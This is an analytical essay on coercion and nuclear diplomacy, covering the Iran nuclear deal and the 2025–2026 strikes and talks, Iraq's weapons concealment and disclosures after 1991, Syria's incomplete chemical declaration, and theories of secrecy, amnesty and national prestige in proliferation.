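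They also had to deal with people who might wreck the agreement. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a future president could cancel it with "the stroke of a pen". The White House then negotiated a law under which Congress could block the deal only with enough votes to override a veto. To stop Israel from bombing Iran, it withheld the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that Israel wanted, and sent so many senior visitors to Israel that one would usually have been there during an attack. Pauly notes that Iran began serious bargaining after the danger of an Israeli strike had passed, which is evidence against the view that threats alone explain the agreement.

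Much of this evidence comes from American officials, who were guessing at Iranian thinking and had their own record to defend. In April 2015 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was still predicting that the Americans would laugh at his negotiators after getting what they wanted. Assurance therefore seems to explain how the two governments reached a deal better than it explains why Iran agreed to negotiate. Sanctions and the prospect of keeping some enrichment explain more of Iran's decision to negotiate.

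### What did the critics object to?

Opponents of the agreement thought it postponed the problem and paid Iran to wait. Iran could begin installing faster centrifuges after ten years and enrich as much uranium as it liked after fifteen, all without breaking the agreement. Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero by about the thirteenth year.

The critics also objected to what the agreement left out. John Bolton, who became Donald Trump's national security adviser in 2018, complained that it had not ended Iran's missile tests, its support for terrorism or its expansion in the region. Sanctions relief could make these problems worse by giving the government more to spend. Iran's economy grew by 13.4 per cent in 2016, largely because it could sell oil again. The documents that Israel stole gave critics another argument, because they showed that Iran had lied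 about its past weapons work and had carefully stored the results.

Obama's team deliberately left out the other disputes, because Iran would not trade away its missiles and each new subject gave both governments another reason to walk out. This reasonably answers the objection about missiles and regional conduct, though it did little to reassure Iran's neighbours. The objection to the expiry dates is harder to answer, because a temporary cap is worth having only if governments use the time to arrange something better, and nobody could promise that they would.

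Even so, the United States' withdrawal in 2018 brought forward what the agreement's critics feared. The agreement would have limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent until about 2031, but Iran broke that limit in 2019 and was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021.

### Maximum pressure

Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions, a policy his administration called "maximum pressure". The other parties to the deal opposed the withdrawal, but the United States threatened to penalise any of their companies that kept trading with Iran. A year later it stopped exempting countries that still bought Iranian oil from the sanctions. According to Pauly, Iran's currency reserves fell from $122.5 billion in 2018 to $4 billion in 2020.

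Iran responded by breaking the limits one at a time, mostly in ways it could reverse. It let its stockpile grow, restarted enrichment at Fordow and enriched to higher levels. It also attacked a Saudi oil facility and harassed ships in the Persian Gulf. The policy did severe economic damage, but the programme it was supposed to restrict grew faster than before.

Joe Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021. His negotiators settled most of the technical questions, but Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again under a later president. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

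Enriching to 60 per cent brought Iran very close to weapons-grade material. In the earlier example, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium has about 12 left when it reaches 60 per cent, 7 of them uranium-235. It needs to remove only about 4 more to reach 90 per cent. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

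### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

Trump returned to office in 2025 and reopened talks that spring. At the end of May, TRT Global's *Иран готов заморозить обогащение урана*, citing Reuters, reported that Iran might suspend enrichment for a year. In return, Iran wanted the United States to recognise its right to peaceful nuclear technology and release its frozen oil revenue. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and American officials had not confirmed receiving the offer.

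On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations (date from The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). The United States joined the attack on 22 June, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

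The bombing destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*, a Reuters story carried by Ynet. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the bombing had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons, but that Iran could rebuild. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported his remarks and added that before the war the agency had found no sign of a systematic weapons programme.

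Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attack. In September it agreed in Cairo to let inspectors back, and they visited several undamaged sites. Later that month the European governments used snapback to restore the UN sanctions, a few weeks before their right to do so expired. Their reasons, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, were that Iran had not entered direct talks with Washington, fully resumed cooperation with inspectors or accounted for its uranium. The restored sanctions froze Iranian assets abroad, banned arms deals and penalised missile development. Iran responded by halting the Cairo agreement.

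The Europeans would have lost the threat if they had waited much longer. But carrying it out produced neither an account of the uranium nor access to the bombed plants, and it left the Security Council with little more to threaten. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council again, with Russia and China among the three against. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the Council was unlikely to act.

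### War and talks in 2026

Talks resumed in Oman on 6 February 2026. Immediately afterwards the United States announced new sanctions on Iran's oil shipping, and Trump signed an order for tariffs on countries that trade with Iran. The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that missiles were "never negotiable" (AFP, *Iranian FM looks to more nuclear talks, but warns US*, 2026). After a second round in Geneva, Araghchi announced that the two governments had agreed on "guiding principles". The American vice-president, JD Vance, replied that Iran had still not accepted Trump's red lines (Millard, *Iran upbeat after US talks but Vance says 'red lines' not met*, 2026).

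By then Trump had ordered two aircraft carriers to the region. AFP's *Iran vows to defend itself but sees diplomatic solution to US standoff* reported that his envoy, Steve Witkoff, said the president was curious why Iran had not "capitulated". A third round of talks ended without a deal on 26 February, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked.

Iran had good reason to believe the threat, because it had been at war with both countries eight months earlier. Its refusal fits Pauly's assurance dilemma, since Israel had attacked during the previous talks and Iran could not be sure that concessions would prevent another attack. But Washington also wanted more than it had accepted in 2015, including an end to enrichment, so the size of the demands may explain the refusal just as well.

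The heaviest fighting wound down in April. Iran kept control of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil and gas, and the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports. In June, AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) described a fragile ceasefire in which both governments were still carrying out attacks.

Diplomats seem to have made some progress that month. American officials said the talks had narrowed to four nuclear issues before new strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*. Madhani, Keaten and Kim reported in *US, Iranian negotiators enter 2nd day of talks after rough start* that on 22 June negotiators in Switzerland began a second day of talks on a permanent end to the war.

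Araghchi later said that fighting had resumed only 15 days after the June ceasefire agreement. He said both presidents had signed the Islamabad memorandum, but it was no longer an option because Washington had broken an important provision. This is his account, which the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) took from Al Jazeera.

Since then the two governments have argued mainly about shipping. According to *Iranians have left Doha talks, draft proposal for US deal being circulated* (2026), Iran drew up a seven-step plan in September to reopen the strait and end the blockade, and Trump rejected it. Iran then offered to reopen the strait within two days of the United States lifting the blockade and the sanctions. The war had given Iran something new to bargain with, the strait, and its nuclear programme was left for later talks.

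### The reported November proposal

On 9 November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent. Iran would dilute its 60 per cent uranium, perhaps with another country's help, and readmit inspectors. In return it would receive $6 billion to $9 billion of its frozen funds, and the blockade would end as the strait reopened. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) and Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) repeated the story, but both relied on Al Arabiya's unnamed sources. No major news agency appears to have confirmed the enrichment figure or the sum.

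Other accounts from the same week describe something more modest. Business Standard's *Iran reviewing Qatar's proposals on nuclear deal with US amid war*, citing regional officials, outlined a two-day plan from Qatar. On the first day the United States would lift the blockade and release some money, and Iran would let inspectors into the bombed sites. On the second day Iran would reopen the strait. Talks about uranium would come only after that. *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) reported that an Iranian official had told Reuters that Iran had sent its own nuclear proposal, but would discuss it only once Washington had met seven demands.

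Similar reports in May had come to nothing. Al Arabiya reported that month that Iran had offered to limit enrichment to 3.5 per cent, according to ARY News' *Iran shows flexibility in nuclear talks with US, Al Arabiya reports* (2026). Later in May, a hard-line Iranian commentator claimed that Washington had offered a 3.67 per cent limit and about $25 billion, though he doubted that Washington would accept the limit in the end, according to Iran International's *US proposed $25B asset release and 3.67% enrichment cap for Iran* (2026).

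On 13 November, four days after the Al Arabiya story, the IAEA reported that Iran had ruled out a return to regular monitoring "under the present circumstances". Trump had suggested the day before that he did not need a deal. On 17 November American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). By 4 December an American official had said that no direct or serious talks were under way, and Trump had put off any decision until the new year. Lebanon 24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران* attributes this to a single outlet, Axios.

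### Iran's demand for guarantees

In 2021 Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave another agreement, and it now wants one against another war. A month before the war of 2026, its vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, asked what would stop Washington from attacking during negotiations again, according to TRT Haber's *İran, ABD ile müzakereye açık olduğunu yineledi*. In November Araghchi asked what use a deal would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war restarted. Mediafax's *Ministrul de Externe al Iranului spune că vrea să pună capăt războiului*, citing Reuters, reports that he wanted a guarantee against a new war.

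Iran has attached the same condition to inspections. In a joint statement to the IAEA's board in November, Iran, Russia and China called for "credible assurances" that attacks and threats would not recur. Al-Manar republished the statement from Iranian media in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The United States added to the distrust by offering a $20 million reward for information about Iranian nuclear work, which Iran said might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi had to promise that his staff would protect confidential information.

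Iran has an obvious interest in blaming its secrecy on others, and the NPT does not exempt members from inspections when they feel threatened. The guarantee would also be hard to provide, even if Washington were willing. A US president cannot bind his successors and has only limited control over Israel. The United States left the 2015 agreement even though the Security Council had endorsed it. Iran would get more use from money it could spend at once than from another promise, which may be why the reported proposals pair the release of funds with the return of inspectors.

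### What did force achieve, and at what cost?

Bombing put much of Iran's enrichment equipment out of action, which talks had not done since 2015. When Israel attacked, Iran was probably less than a week from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and negotiators had obtained at most an unconfirmed offer of a one-year pause. Supporters of the strikes can fairly argue that the results of the bombing should be compared with that situation rather than with the 2015 limits, which had collapsed long before.

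Those limits did more while they lasted. They removed nearly all the enriched uranium and most of the centrifuges, and inspectors could confirm this. The attacks have not produced better terms so far. Trump opposed any Iranian enrichment in 2025, and the White House still called it a red line in April 2026. By May he was reportedly willing to accept a 20-year suspension. If the November report is accurate, he has since moved to the same percentage that Obama accepted. Araghchi refuses to send the enriched uranium abroad, which Iran agreed to do in 2015.

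The most serious harm has been the loss of information. The IAEA's guidelines call for it to check highly enriched uranium every month, and by November 2026 it had not checked Iran's for 17 months. It cannot say where the uranium is or rule out that Iran has diverted some of it. Inspectors have also never seen the Isfahan plant that Iran declared just before the bombing, and they do not know exactly where it is. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

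Iran's enriched uranium may be buried under rubble, or Iran may have moved it. If it is still usable, Iran has already done nearly all the enrichment work for about ten bombs, and a small hidden plant could do the rest. Further bombing cannot remove that risk unless the attackers know where the uranium is. The International Atomic Energy Agency expects that fully accounting for the stockpile would be slow and difficult even if Iran readmitted inspectors.

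## How does secrecy affect pressure and negotiation?

Since inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, other governments have been bargaining over a stockpile they cannot locate. Some governments try to hide their weapons programmes from the start. Hidden programmes attract no sanctions or air strikes until somebody finds them. But a government cannot trade a programme away without first admitting that it exists, and if it is caught lying, other governments will doubt its next declaration.

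A government that has given up its weapons may still hide its past work if it expects a smaller penalty from silence than from confession. Suppose confession would bring a penalty of 20, discovery would bring 40, and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of discovering the work themselves. The expected penalty for silence is 12, so the government says nothing. If it learns that inspectors have good evidence and raises its estimate of that chance to 60 per cent, the expected penalty for silence rises to 24 and it confesses. Cutting the penalty for confession to 10 would also have persuaded it, even at the original 30 per cent.

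### Governments that hide

Vipin Narang sorts governments that have considered building nuclear weapons by their strategy. Hedgers, such as Japan and West Germany, keep the option open. Sprinters, such as the Soviet Union and China, build as fast as they can. Sheltered pursuers, such as Israel and Pakistan, rely on a powerful ally to tolerate the work. Governments that fear attack or sanctions and have no such ally tend to hide their programmes. Narang's hiders include Iraq, Taiwan and South Africa, and he also discusses Libya, Syria and Iran.

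Of these six, only South Africa built a bomb. Taiwan's programme ended after one of its scientists informed on it, and in 2007 Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor before it started up. Hiding a programme therefore looks like a poor strategy, although a government that hid one and quietly dropped it might never appear on the list.

Secrecy also slows the work. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. According to Pauly, this ruled out the plutonium route and large-scale centrifuge enrichment. The scientists made most progress with an older method that separates uranium isotopes with magnets, which they first got to work in 1986. But the concealment succeeded. Israeli intelligence began to hear about the enrichment work only in 1989, and its extent surprised the United States after the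 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons within a few years if it had not invaded Kuwait.

Even the ruler of a secretive state may not know what his weapons programme is doing. According to an article in War on the Rocks, neither Saddam nor Libya's Muammar Gaddafi understood nuclear science, and their scientists told them only selected facts.

### Iraq destroys its weapons without records

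The UN Security Council ended the Gulf War in April 1991 with Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new inspectorate, UNSCOM, oversaw the chemical, biological and missile disarmament, and the IAEA oversaw the nuclear work. The sanctions the Council had imposed over the invasion of Kuwait stayed in force. Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals, so it badly needed them lifted.

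Two sets of sources show how Iraqi leaders responded. American forces captured tapes of Saddam's meetings in 2003, and Pauly draws heavily on them. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, has also collected the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes a leadership with no good choice, because new revelations would make other governments less willing to lift the sanctions, but continued denial would also keep them in place.

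Braut-Hegghammer (2023) recounted in a lecture at Oxford that Iraq's weapons scientists recommended confessing to everything at once, because inspectors could go anywhere and nobody could hide programmes that had employed thousands of people. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what he thought foreigners already knew.

The plan failed within weeks. Inspectors led by David Kay photographed a convoy of trucks carrying nuclear equipment away from a base they had come to search. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered the government a way out by suggesting that it had perhaps misread the resolution. Iraqi officials insisted that there was no nuclear weapons programme, then admitted within days that there had been one.

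In October 1991 the CIA concluded that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its weapons options open, rather than from fear of exposing its past. This was a sensible judgement at the time. Saddam had ordered centrifuge work to resume just after the war, according to Mahdi Obeidi, who ran it. But Saddam soon changed his mind, and Braut-Hegghammer argues that the CIA and several governments never seriously reconsidered their view of Iraq's motives.

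Iraq still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. Instead of handing them over, it secretly destroyed them in 1991, along with most of the records that could have proved it had done so. Officials who later admitted this said they had feared an attack if they revealed yet more weapons. As part of the cover-up, Obeidi had to strip his centrifuge laboratory, remove the surrounding topsoil and build a replica with no trace of enriched uranium.

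Inspectors in Iraq were trying to account for every warhead, but this was no longer possible. In 1992 they privately told the American and British governments that Iraq no longer threatened its region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting, but the sanctions stayed in place.

### The defection of Hussein Kamel

For the next few years, Iraq mostly admitted what inspectors could already show. When Kay's team asked about Al-Atheer, a site for nuclear weapons design, and threatened to destroy eight buildings unless it got better answers, Saddam let the team destroy them. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping for immediate sanctions relief. When none came, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait in 1994, planning to withdraw them in exchange for relief, but he had to back down.

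Early in 1995 UNSCOM presented evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it so that France and Russia could argue for lifting the sanctions. Kamel replied that a confession would reopen every closed file, because Iraq had hidden the biological work inside its chemical declarations. The officials also had personal reasons for silence. Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and the officials privately talked about the Nuremberg trials. In July they settled on an implausible compromise. Iraq admitted that it had made large amounts of biological agent but denied that it had put any into weapons.

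On 7 August Kamel quarrelled with Saddam's family and fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads, a foreign purchasing network and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb in 1990. Saddam's security staff listed everything Kamel knew, and Iraq disclosed all of it. Officials tried to blame him for the concealment by packing documents, computer disks and centrifuge parts into boxes, locking them in a henhouse on his farm and hinting that inspectors should look there.

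A CIA review in 2004 concluded that Iraq's admissions had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that its major concealment had ended in 1995. But at the time, the admissions went beyond what the UN had suspected, and they convinced Western analysts that Iraq was a skilled liar that told the truth only when caught. Kamel had predicted this reaction, which he later caused himself.

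### Why Iraq stopped cooperating

As early as August 1991, Saddam complained on tape that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread". His mistrust deepened after 1995, when UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq had hidden things and asked to visit military sites and palaces. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

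American statements supported this view. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the idea that the sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until that year, later said that American politics had made it impossible to lift them. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. That October, Congress made Saddam's removal official policy, and in December the inspectors left just before four days of American and British bombing.

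In a meeting shortly before the break, Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". Tapes of such meetings are imperfect evidence, since Saddam may have been performing for his ministers, and Braut-Hegghammer found that some senior officials did not believe him. But he had little reason to invent a weakness, and the search after 2003 proved him right.

Iraq let inspectors return in late 2002 under the threat of invasion. It submitted thousands of pages about its past programmes but removed some details it had declared before, because they concerned work that could have had a military use. It also told its staff never to mention nerve gas in messages. Iraq had no nerve gas and gave the order to avoid trouble, but outsiders took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding evidence. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

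### Foreign threats or a disobedient bureaucracy?

Pauly and Braut-Hegghammer agree on most of these events but explain them differently. Braut-Hegghammer emphasises how badly the Iraqi state worked. In early 2003 the official in charge of dealing with inspectors spent hours pleading with his staff to follow orders and cooperate, and some still refused. Others had buried centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall.

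Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that Iraqi leaders held back because each confession seemed likely to bring more punishment, and the United States did nothing to persuade them otherwise. They disagree less than he suggests, because she also criticises the Americans for their fixed beliefs and cites Albright's statement as the point when Iraq lost its reason to cooperate.

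The evidence favours Pauly's account of the period before August 1995, when the leadership deliberately concealed its past, and Braut-Hegghammer's account of the period afterwards, when it ordered disclosure but did not fully get it. Pauly also concedes that his theory cannot explain why Saddam let inspectors back in 2002, when he had less assurance than ever. If Pauly alone were right, a believable promise of sanctions relief would have been enough to get the truth out of Iraq. If Braut-Hegghammer is also right, Iraq's answers would have contained gaps and contradictions even with such a promise, and inspectors would have needed to allow for them.

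A third explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still armed. UN inspectors suggested this in 1992, and American investigators concluded much the same after the war. Pauly found no new evidence for it in the Iraqi records.

### Can doubt alone start a war?

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a government that is unsure how close a rival is to building a bomb. Without a deal, it monitors the rival's programme and attacks if a bomb seems imminent. But the rival may finish a bomb before the government notices, or the government may attack a programme that is nowhere near success.

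This can happen even when inspectors find nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war would do the watching government 40 units of harm and a rival's bomb would do it 100. The government should attack if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the rival has a hidden programme that will produce a bomb. A clean inspection lowers its estimate of that chance more if the inspectors were likely to find a real programme.

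| Belief before the inspection | Chance that inspectors would find a real programme | Belief after they find nothing | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 29% | No |
| 50% | 10% | 47% | Yes |
| 95% | 60% | 88% | Yes |

In each of these cases, the rival may have no programme. In the second row, an inspection that finds nothing is almost worthless as evidence, because the rival has a reputation for hiding things. This happened to Iraq because other governments learned from the henhouse documents that years of inspections could miss a great deal.

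Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro apply similar reasoning to the 2003 invasion of Iraq in a post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. They argue that the United States invaded mainly to prevent a suspected Iraqi nuclear bomb. A critic replied on the same blog that there was no uncertainty to model, because everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. If the critic is right, the case fits the third row, where inspections can hardly change the government's mind because it is already sure.

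Other scholars doubt that weapons were the main reason for the war. One school, described in Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), holds that the United States invaded to preserve its dominance. Pauly reports that Bush said privately in March 2003 that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. Iraq therefore clearly shows how past deception keeps later honesty from being believed, but it is less certain that better information would have prevented the war.

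Bas and Coe also conclude that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. This seems to contradict Coe's earlier finding that good intelligence helps deals last. A likely explanation is that, without a deal, a government that trusts its intelligence can wait longer before attacking, which makes it safer for its rival to start a programme.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Ships carried the last of the declared stock out of the country in June 2014, during a civil war, and other countries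 destroyed most of it.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. It later added a plant for making the poison ricin, and inspectors found traces of nerve agents at a military research site where Syria had declared none. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. By the time Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues with the declaration, and 19 were unresolved. Several concerned large quantities of chemicals or munitions that Syria might never have declared.

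The new government promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. That spring the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme. Assad's government had declared 27 production facilities. Inspectors still had to establish what each site had held, but looting and Israeli air strikes had damaged some of the evidence.

Inspectors faced similar gaps in the paperwork in Iraq and Syria. Iraq's missing weapons no longer existed, but the Syrian government had kept the means to make sarin. Iraq had lost a war and had to admit inspectors everywhere, and Braut-Hegghammer notes that no country has gone through anything like its disarmament by the UN before or since. In Syria, inspectors worked mainly from the government's own declaration. The Syrian deal still removed a large stock of chemical weapons from a war zone, which air strikes could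 not have done safely.

### Who reveals the proof?

A government that discovers a secret programme does not have to announce it. Nutt and Pauly (2021) argue in *Caught Red-Handed* that its choice depends on how much leverage it has. A powerful government has reason to keep the proof to itself, because it can threaten to publish it while still letting the target back down without humiliation. A weaker one tends to share the proof privately with governments that have more leverage. If it does not trust them to act, it publishes the proof, so that they would look hypocritical if they did nothing. The paper's cases are Taiwan, Libya, South Africa and North Korea.

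Showing a target the evidence in private also makes it easier for the target to confess, because confessing reveals nothing new. Pauly thinks this helped in Libya, where American and British officials showed the government how much they knew.

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an enforcer may also stay silent because exposing one violator could encourage others, by showing that the rules are widely broken and by frightening the violator's neighbours. They model an enforcer, a violator and a third state that might copy the violator. The enforcer publishes its evidence if exposure would make the violator stop, or if it would not affect whether the third state builds a bomb. It hides the evidence when the violator would carry on regardless and the third state would follow if it knew.

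Hiding a violation works only if the third state remains unsure what the violator is doing. If it could work that out, the enforcer would bear the burden of a cover-up and gain nothing. Another assumption of the model is that an international inspectorate, unlike a government, always reports what it finds.

This offers another explanation for Washington's public silence about the suspected South African test of 1979. Sarkar treats that silence as weak enforcement, but an enforcer that cannot stop a violator may stay quiet to protect the rules. One that wants to avoid a quarrel with a useful partner or protect a spy would also stay quiet, so telling these motives apart requires internal records.

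*The Disclosure Dilemma*, also by Carnegie and Carson, is about protecting spies. Governments often want to expose a violation but fear revealing how they learned of it. An international body can help if it can check secret evidence without spreading it. But closer ties with intelligence agencies make inspectors look like spies. Iraqi officials resisted searches partly because they thought foreign agencies would use the searches to eavesdrop.

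### Amnesty or full disclosure?

A coercer that learns of past weapons work can demand a full account of it, or stop pursuing the matter in return for limits on future work. The Security Council demanded a full account from Iraq and did not offer to forgive what Iraq disclosed. The governments that negotiated with Iran in 2015 came closer to offering an amnesty. That December, the IAEA's board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work, although Iran's answers had been incomplete. Inspectors were still able to verify the new limits on enrichment.

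How much inspectors need to know about a past weapons programme depends partly on the weapon. Plutonium and enriched uranium last for thousands of years, so a few missing kilograms could still become a bomb. Much of the sarin that Iraq made in the 1980s had probably decayed by 2003, so an exact count of old shells mattered less than confidence that Iraq was making no new ones. A full history can still reveal suppliers, hidden sites and trained staff, which inspectors need to know about to detect a restart.

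Amnesty may also lead other governments to conclude that they can cheat first and confess later. The coercer could reduce this risk by setting a deadline, with light penalties for everything declared by then and heavy ones for anything inspectors found afterwards. But the officials who know most may still have reason to lie, because no sanctions committee can forgive the testing of weapons on prisoners.

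The target also has to believe the promise. Blix offered Iraq a face-saving excuse in 1991, but he had no power over the sanctions or the American air force. An amnesty would have required the governments that controlled both to state in advance what relief Iraq would get for an honest declaration, and to grant it even if the declaration shocked them.

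## Does national prestige make a programme harder to give up?

In 1991 Hans Blix tried to let Iraq admit its nuclear weapons work without losing face. Such gestures could matter a lot if a weapons programme is a source of national pride. A leader may have spent years presenting the programme as proof of the country's scientific standing or independence. If he then ends it because a foreign government tells him to, he gives up the weapon and also looks weak to his generals, his voters and his neighbours.

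A hypothetical example shows how prestige could block a deal. Suppose a leader values the security a programme gives him at 20 points, and sanctions will do him 30 points of harm if he continues. If he yields to a public ultimatum, he loses the programme and another 15 points in standing. He would lose 35 by stopping and 30 by continuing, so he continues. If the same demand reaches him privately and yielding loses him only 5 in standing, he would lose 25 by stopping, so he gives way. Harsher sanctions might also work, unless they make the dispute more public and the retreat more humiliating.

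Much depends on what the country is proud of. A country proud of its engineers may accept a limited civilian programme in place of weapons, but such a programme is a poor substitute if the country's leaders see the bomb itself as the mark of a great power.

### Why do governments want the bomb?

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) compares three explanations. In the security model, a state builds nuclear weapons to meet a foreign threat, usually a rival's bomb. In the domestic politics model, the weapons serve particular interests at home, such as a nuclear agency that wants a larger budget. In the norms model, building or renouncing them symbolises how modern a state is and what it stands for. Prestige belongs mainly to the norms model, though politicians can also exploit it at home.

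Most American officials and scholars at the time thought security alone explained why states sought nuclear weapons. Sagan argues that each model explains some cases well and others badly. Two models often fit the same case. India's 1974 test looks like a response to China, which had defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. But India tested ten years after China did, so it may have had other motives.

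South Africa is a clearer case for the security model. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that his country had built its bombs because it feared Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops in Angola. The government kept its six weapons secret. It reportedly planned to reveal them if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, and if necessary test one over the ocean, to frighten the United States into helping. Prestige can hardly have been the main motive, because secret weapons win no admiration. Secrecy also let South Africa dismantle the weapons before anyone could publicly demand it.

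The three models imply different policies, which can conflict. An American nuclear guarantee addresses an ally's security fears, but it also makes nuclear weapons seem useful and respectable, which weakens the norm against having them.

Farago (2025) defends the security model against Sagan. He accepts that domestic politics and norms influence nuclear decisions, but argues that security concerns shape both. For instance, a public that feels threatened may become prouder of its weapons. If so, the threat would be partly responsible for the pride, and reducing it would do more to end a weapons programme than flattering the government.

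### Pride and fear

Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, looks instead at individual leaders. He thinks the consequences of building a bomb are too uncertain for anyone to calculate. In a commentary for Smith College, he cites a count of 34 separate dilemmas that Indian elites debated when considering whether to build one. He argues that leaders facing this uncertainty fall back on their idea of what their nation is.

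The book's chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* sorts these ideas into four types, each with its own emotions. The types depend on whether the leader sees the main foreign rival as an enemy or as a competitor who shares some larger identity, and on whether he thinks his own nation is naturally the rival's equal or its inferior.

| | Rival is a competitor | Rival is an enemy |
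|---|---|---|
| **We are their equals or superiors** | Sportsmanlike nationalist (pride) | Oppositional nationalist (pride and fear) |
| **We are below them** | Sportsmanlike subaltern (neither) | Oppositional subaltern (fear) |

Leaders who are set on getting the bomb are nearly always oppositional nationalists, meaning that they both fear an enemy and take pride in their nation. Pride alone is not enough to make a leader seek the bomb. It convinces leaders that the nation can stand up to its enemy, while fear makes them overestimate threats, miss nuance and act in haste.

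If Hymans is right, sanctions deserve less credit than Nicholas Miller gives them, because most leaders never wanted a bomb. Hymans points out that many states able to build one had already refrained before the mid-1970s, when the treaty system began to have much influence. But the rulers of South Korea and Taiwan wanted a bomb enough to start work on one and still backed down under American pressure, so a leader's desire for the weapon does not settle what his government will do.

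The theory is also hard to test. A researcher who already knows which leaders built the bomb may find pride and fear more readily in their speeches than in those of other leaders. Researchers therefore have to measure identity using evidence unrelated to nuclear policy.

### Do offers of money backfire?

Psychologists call something a "sacred value" if a person refuses to trade it for any material gain. Earlier studies of Israelis and Palestinians found that people who held such values reacted with more outrage when a peace deal included money. In *Emerging sacred values* (2009), Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues asked whether Iran's nuclear programme, a much newer cause, could produce the same reaction.

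Seventy-five Iranians answered an online survey in English, which participants were asked to forward to people they knew. Nearly all had a university degree. Eight, or 11 per cent, said Iran should not give up its nuclear programme however great the benefits. Just over half said giving it up would be acceptable if the benefits were large enough.

Half the participants then read about a deal in which Iran would give up the programme and the United States would drastically cut its military aid to Israel. The other half read the same offer with $40 billion from the European Union added. Participants predicted how other Iranians would react, because asking for their own views seemed too sensitive. Among the eight who held the sacred value, those who read the offer with the money predicted more anger and less approval. The money made no difference to the other participants' predictions.

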